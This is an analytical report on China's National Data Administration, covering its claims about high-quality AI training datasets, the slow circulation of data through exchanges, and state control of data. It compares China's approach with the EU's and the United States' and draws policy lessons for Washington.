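| June 2025 | 35,000 | 400 | 11 |
| March 2026 | 116,000 | 960 | 8 |
| June 2026 | 120,000 | 1,565 | 13 |
| August 2026 | 126,000 | 1,815 | 14 |

A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, measures storage space, and text takes up very little of it. At roughly four bytes a token, the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max would fill about 0.14 petabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the August total. Most of the NDA's total must be video, images, scans and sensor readings. These can be valuable for robots or medicine, but they take up a lot of space whether or not they are useful. Recording the same factory floor at a higher resolution would raise the total without necessarily teaching a model anything new.

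The growth is odd. Between March and June 2026, the number of datasets rose by about 3% and their volume by 63%. If new datasets account for all the added volume, they were on average about 18 times as large as existing ones. It seems more likely that existing datasets grew or that the agency began counting differently. The jump from 35,000 to 116,000 datasets in nine months also suggests that organisations were at least partly relabelling collections they already had.

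Far fewer of these datasets are on the national platform where developers are supposed to find them. The platform opened for trial use in April 2026. By the end of May, 516 organisations had passed its checks and it had published 1,350 datasets. 金融界's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026), which the financial news site labels as AI-generated, puts the number of datasets at just over 1,700 by late August. If that is right, the platform listed about one in 75 of the datasets that the NDA says exist. The others may be in use inside the organisations that built them, or for sale elsewhere, but an outside developer would have trouble finding them.

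The totals also count what organisations have built, whether or not anyone has trained a model on it. Better evidence would be a developer naming one of the datasets in a model's documentation, or a test of the same model with and without it. The agency's own remarks suggest that demand is still weak. In July 2026 it was trying to build a market consensus on "paying for quality data", which would hardly be necessary if many developers were already buying it. In November, the People's Daily reported on a meeting in Xiamen at which officials said that AI companies no longer ask whether there is data but whether there is enough high-quality data of the right kind. The meeting sensibly called for more labelling by experts and for datasets to start from what developers need, which implies that too many existing datasets did not.

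### Why so little data moves

In their August brief, the commission's staff conclude that the exchanges have not solved the problem of trust, that much of the data on them is duplicated or of poor quality, and that big technology companies still keep their data to themselves. But they see a new industry of firms that clean, value and check data, and they think it will make trading data easier even if most trading stays off the exchanges. They expect the most growth in older industries such as farming, health care and logistics, where companies have less reason to guard their data.

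The evidence of progress is weaker than that of the obstacles. It consists largely of cases that the NDA and provincial governments chose to publish, such as a system in Wuhan that uses traffic data to improve medicine deliveries. The cases may well describe good public services, but they don't show that anyone has built a better AI model.

Cory is more pessimistic. In his April testimony, he argued that the rules Beijing built to control data, including security exemptions and broad powers of state access, also stop data from circulating. On this view, a new agency can't fix the problem. His main example, Fuling, only partly supports him. The lawyers there complained mostly that the rules on transfer and ownership were missing or unclear, and Beijing could fix that without giving up any control.

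Schaefer interprets the security rules differently, as guardrails that let companies trade with confidence once they know what is forbidden. But he thinks Beijing has gone so far that the rules now defeat their purpose. Unlike Cory, he expects officials to keep adjusting them. That will be hard for personal data. Schaefer and Arcesati found almost no personal data on the exchanges, because the Personal Information Protection Law requires the informed consent of every person whose data a company passes on. Relaxing that requirement would help sellers but weaken people's privacy.

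Looser rules alone would not be enough, because a company like Tencent would want to keep its best data from rivals, as American companies do. The NDA has more influence over hospitals, utilities and state-owned manufacturers, whose records are among those developers most lack. Schaefer thinks opening up such data takes about 20 years to produce benefits. If so, it is too early to call the agency a failure, but Chinese developers who need data now will mostly have to collect it themselves or buy it privately.

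## State control of data, compared with the EU and the United States

The NDA's programme could increase the state's power over data even if AI developers benefit little from it. Analysts who say it increases that power mean at least one of three things: the state can obtain data that companies hold, it decides where data may go, or it decides what data may contain. The evidence differs for each, and European and American governments do some of the same things.

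### Access to companies' data

Cory argues that Chinese law requires companies to classify their data, protect it and get approval before sending much of it abroad, but places no comparable duties on the state towards them. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" intelligence work. According to Cory, no independent court can review the state's demands for data, and nobody has to disclose them.

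Experts disagree about how much the intelligence law requires. In 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security warned businesses that Chinese companies running data centres might have to share data secretly, even where local law forbids it. Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate thinks it is far from clear that the law was meant to make companies actively help gather information. Cory accepts that Daum may be right but thinks it matters little, because a company that objected to a demand would have no independent court to appeal to. The lack of independent courts is a good reason to think the state could force companies to share data, but it isn't evidence of how often the state does so.

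*China's Data Strategy* (Boullenois, 2021), a brief for the EU's Institute for Security Studies, offers evidence of state use of data inside China. It points to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data system known for its role in mass surveillance in Xinjiang. There is little evidence about such use overseas. Cory reports that Chinese platforms held about half of the e-commerce market across Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines in 2024. He also reports that none of the major Chinese platforms in Southeast Asia publishes figures on government requests for data, whereas American cloud companies do. He concedes that public evidence is not enough to determine whether Beijing set out to collect foreign data this way or the data is a by-product of commercial expansion.

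Cory thinks the state's legal powers make its intentions less important. He is probably right for a government deciding whether to store its records with a Chinese cloud company, since that government has to plan for what could happen. But because of secrecy, neither the existence of these powers nor the lack of documented cases shows whether the state has used them.

The intelligence law and the Xinjiang platform are older than the NDA. Hoffman better explains what the agency adds. The data exchanges verify their participants, log transactions and keep audit trails, and the Data Security Law requires them to give data to the police and state security agencies on demand. The June 2026 dataset plan also puts datasets under state oversight from collection to audit, in a system it calls "physically distributed but logically centralized". A hospital, for example, could keep its scans on its own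 servers while listing them in a national catalogue that officials manage. Officials could then look up what each hospital holds instead of having to ask.

The phrase comes from a 2015 plan for sharing records between departments, so the NDA is continuing an older project. Hoffman expects the new datasets to strengthen policing and the social credit system, both of which the plan covers. The social credit system pools official records of whether people and companies pay their debts and follow the rules.

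The same features also have ordinary commercial uses. An audit trail helps a buyer check where a dataset came from and whether the seller had the right to sell it. A catalogue entry doesn't contain the scans. Hoffman argues from the system's design and gives no example of police taking data from an exchange or the new platform. She also says that progress in linking social credit records has been uneven. The system's reach is still small, since most data deals bypass the exchanges and the national platform lists only a fraction of the official datasets. It best covers public bodies and state-owned companies, which the state could already direct.

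The CAC monitors private companies more directly. According to Cory, since May 2025 any company that handles the personal information of more than ten million people has had to audit its compliance every two years, and the CAC can order an outside audit of any company it considers a material risk. European privacy regulators can also audit companies, but the companies can challenge them in court.

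Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argue that collecting, standardising and circulating data makes it easier for the state to use, even when the purpose is economic. That seems right in general, but one of their examples is speculative. They say the voice-recognition company iFlytek, which has some of the largest data assets on its books, may have put a price on surveillance data. The United States restricted exports to iFlytek in 2019 over its alleged role in the repression of Uyghurs, but the staff have no evidence of what the company's data contains.

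### Where data may go

Consumer credit is the clearest case of the state redirecting data inside China. Technology companies held records of how hundreds of millions of people borrowed and repaid, and the central bank wanted those records in a shared credit bureau. It launched one, Baihang, in March 2018, and eight technology companies each received 8% of the shares. The payments news site PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reported that more than 700 companies were supplying data but that Tencent and Alibaba had refused. An unnamed Baihang employee said only three of the eight technology companies that held shares were cooperating.

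A second bureau, Pudao, followed, this time with majority state ownership. MERICS cites the two bureaus as a case in which the state gained control but companies withheld data and the service got worse. The state's stake has kept growing. A third bureau, Qiantang, also has a state majority, and Caixin Global (2025) reported that state-owned companies would hold at least 70% of a fourth, led by Shanghai Data Group. It also reported that ByteDance and the delivery company Meituan declined to take part, partly because of the regulatory risk.

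Lenders in many countries, not only authoritarian ones, report to credit bureaus so that they can see what a borrower already owes elsewhere. Chinese regulators also had an antitrust reason to loosen the technology companies' hold on credit records. These aims don't explain why the state needs 70% of a bureau, since Baihang was meant to do the same job with a fairly even balance between state-owned and internet companies.

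The state controls data more tightly at the border. Companies can export most ordinary business data without the CAC's approval, but Cory explains that they can't be sure what counts as ordinary because regulators can classify data as "important" after the fact. That classification overrides the exemptions the CAC granted in 2024. In September 2025 the authorities penalised Dior for sending personal information to its French parent company without approval. The Data Security Law also forbids anyone in China to give any data stored there, however trivial, to a foreign court or police force without permission.

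Beijing has loosened some of these rules. By June 2025, free trade zones in five places had published "negative lists" covering 17 industries, and companies in those zones can freely export any data not on a list. Cory doubts that such changes have made much commercial difference so far. Meanwhile, the government has made it harder for foreigners to get information about China. *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024), a MERICS report, found that the authorities were requiring commercial data providers to restrict foreign access, largely because they feared that outsiders would use the information against China. Foreign analysts therefore have fewer ways to check the NDA's claims about its own progress.

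The United States now restricts data exports too. A Justice Department rule limits transfers of bulk sensitive personal data to "countries of concern", including China, on national security grounds. Cory describes the two countries as converging on this point, but the American rule is narrower. It covers listed kinds of data, such as genomic, health and location records, and a few named countries, while China's category of important data is open-ended and its restrictions apply to transfers to any country.

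### What data may say

Hoffman reports that China's official standards for high-quality datasets assess a dataset partly on whether its viewpoint is "correct" and exclude content that violates "socialist core values", the party's official list of national and civic virtues. In her view, this makes state control part of the definition of quality.

The same clause also excludes discriminatory content and material that infringes other people's rights, which Western developers try to filter out too. The political test hardly matters for most of the data the NDA counts, such as lung scans, because it has no political content. It does matter for text, because a model that learned about modern Chinese history only from approved sources would have gaps that no change to its settings could fix. But Chinese developers also train on large amounts of text from outside the NDA's programme, including foreign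 text, so the dataset standard determines only part of what their models learn.

The CAC's rules for AI models go further. Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), a Carnegie Endowment paper, examines the draft regulation on generative AI that the CAC published in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The draft would have required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which Sheehan called a potentially impossible standard for models trained on text from millions of websites. The draft set off an unusually active debate in China about how to keep control of content without crushing a new industry.

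The final rules, which took effect that August, were much weaker on this point. Developers must take effective measures to improve the accuracy and diversity of their training data, but no longer have to guarantee either. They must still use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal information. The rules don't apply to models that companies develop but don't offer to the public in China. The final rules also kept the requirement that a model's output uphold socialist core values.

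A technical standard published in 2024 made the duty more concrete. It directs developers to sample each source before using it and to reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes violations of socialist core values.

According to Sheehan, companies must also register with the CAC any algorithms that could influence public opinion, and disclose how they train them and on which datasets. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. At early meetings, CAC officials reportedly understood so little of the technology that company representatives used metaphors to explain it. The state learns more about what goes into a public chatbot from this registry than from the NDA's standards. But the retreat in 2023 suggests that the state regulates models' outputs more strictly than their training data, because strict rules on training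 data would have held back China's AI development too much.

### How the EU and the United States differ

| Question | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use data? | Companies with rights to hold it, process it or sell products made from it | Companies that collect it, and the users of the devices that produce it | Mostly the company that collected it |
| Who must share it? | Companies, when the state demands it for security or the public interest | Makers of connected devices, when a user asks | No general duty for companies |
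| What limits the state? | Its own approval procedures, with no independent court | Courts, privacy law and independent regulators | Courts, the Privacy Act and Congress |
| Who leads? | The NDA on use and the CAC on security | The European Commission, with national regulators | No single agency |

China creates new property rights for companies that process data, while the EU's Data Act imposes duties on companies that hold it. Cory takes this contrast from a 2024 article in the Journal of International Economic Law. If a farmer's tractor records soil conditions and engine wear, the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets the farmer obtain those records and have the manufacturer send them to a rival repair firm. China's Data Twenty Articles also promise the farmer a copy, but the farmer couldn't enforce that promise in court. The document mainly supports the manufacturer's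 right to hold the records and sell products based on them.

The two systems' rules on personal data look more alike on paper. Boullenois found that China's privacy law protects people from companies in much the same way as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The systems differ in how they treat the state. Shenzhen's 2021 data regulation, which Boullenois considered a possible model for the whole country, called public data a "new type of state-owned asset". It required people and companies to comply when public bodies collected their data, but allowed them to object if the data was inaccurate or infringed their privacy or business secrets.

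*China activates data in the national interest* (Arcesati, 2022) contrasts the EU, which sees itself as the regulator of a free data market, with China, which wants the state to direct where data goes. The EU has fit this description less neatly since the Data Act, which intervenes strongly in the market by forcing manufacturers to share data with their competitors. But this sharing mainly benefits customers and the firms they choose. Public bodies can demand a company's data only in cases of exceptional need, such as a flood or an epidemic, and the company can contest the demand.

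The EU has also moved closer to China's economic aims. In November 2025 the European Commission published a Data Union Strategy to give AI developers more data, partly through "data labs" that help companies find and prepare it. At the same time, the Commission proposed simplifying EU data laws and making it easier to train AI on personal data.

The United States has no equivalent of the NDA. When Boullenois compared the systems in 2021, neither the United States nor the EU had created a legal right to own data. American companies still treat their data as property and protect it through contracts and trade secret law. A developer that wants a hospital's or a manufacturer's records has to negotiate for them.

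Cory emphasises that American companies answer to warrants and court orders on state access to data, and can publish how many demands they receive. This account is generous to the United States, since in 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that US surveillance law did not adequately protect Europeans' data and struck down the main agreement for transferring that data to the United States. But the case also supports his argument, because a private citizen's complaint led to the ruling and Washington later changed its rules in response. China has no independent courts, so nobody could force a similar change there.

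### The World Data Organization

Analysts also disagree about whether China can spread its approach abroad. The World Data Organization, a Beijing-based body that China launched in March 2026, has more than 200 members from about 40 countries, including companies, universities and think tanks. The commission's staff see it as a way for China to export its standards for valuing, registering and grading data. If other countries adopted these standards, Chinese companies could trade data with them more easily, and the standards would be hard to change later.

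Cory calls the organisation the capstone of a decade-long strategy, but he also says it may come to nothing, as China's earlier initiative on cross-border data flows has so far. The sceptical view has more support at present, because the organisation can't make binding rules and joining it doesn't commit a member to Chinese standards. The president of a UN commission spoke at its founding assembly, which Cory takes as a sign of UN recognition, but the speech doesn't commit the UN to anything.

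Beijing may do better by working through established bodies. A Chinese committee that works closely with the CAC already holds the country's seat on the main international committee for cybersecurity and privacy standards. China has also presented its rules for recording data as an asset to the International Accounting Standards Board, which recently added intangible assets to its work plan. The commission's staff acknowledge that the board does not seem to be focusing on data.

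### What Washington should learn

In their August 2026 brief, the commission's staff ask Congress to consider whether the United States needs a national strategy that treats data as an economic asset. They also suggest giving federal agencies six months to list their data and assess its value, and examining whether companies should be able to record data on their balance sheets. The headline of The Star's *US urged to follow China's lead* (2026) is stronger than the brief itself, which does not necessarily represent the commissioners' views. But the vice-chair, Mike Kuiken, called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, in remarks that the Chinese news site Guancha relayed from Reuters. The commission returned to the subject in November, in a chapter of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* titled "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize".

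The accounting idea is the weakest of these, since China's experiment led to the data-backed securities that its regulators stopped approving in June. An inventory of federal data is a better idea, since agencies hold farming, geological and health research data that developers could use. A 2019 law already requires agencies to list their datasets, so the inventory would add an estimate of their value. The federal government has also begun using its own data for AI without a national strategy. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to train scientific models on federal research data under a programme called the Genesis Mission.

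*Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, an article by Aaronson and Moreno for the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that the United States is already copying the wrong part of China's approach. In March 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified data to fight fraud and waste. Press reports said the White House had chosen Palantir, a data analytics company, to combine the records in one database. Palantir denies this. Aaronson and Moreno think such a database would appear to violate the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits how agencies use personal records and lets people see and correct their files. They warn that it would be easier to hack than separate systems and that officials could use it to target critics.

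Aaronson and Moreno also think that people who expect the government to misuse their information may lie or stop providing it, which would make federal datasets less accurate and less representative. This should worry even someone who cares only about AI, though it is a prediction and they don't measure the effect.

Their comparison fits China's pooling of government records better than it fits the NDA's data market. Trump's order had the stated purpose of catching fraud and did not create a way for AI companies to buy data. One can accept their warning and still want a federal data inventory, because valuing geological surveys doesn't require merging tax and benefit records. Health research data, which the commission's staff also want agencies to value, is a harder case because much of it describes individual patients. Congress would have to decide who may train AI on it and whether those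 patients can refuse.
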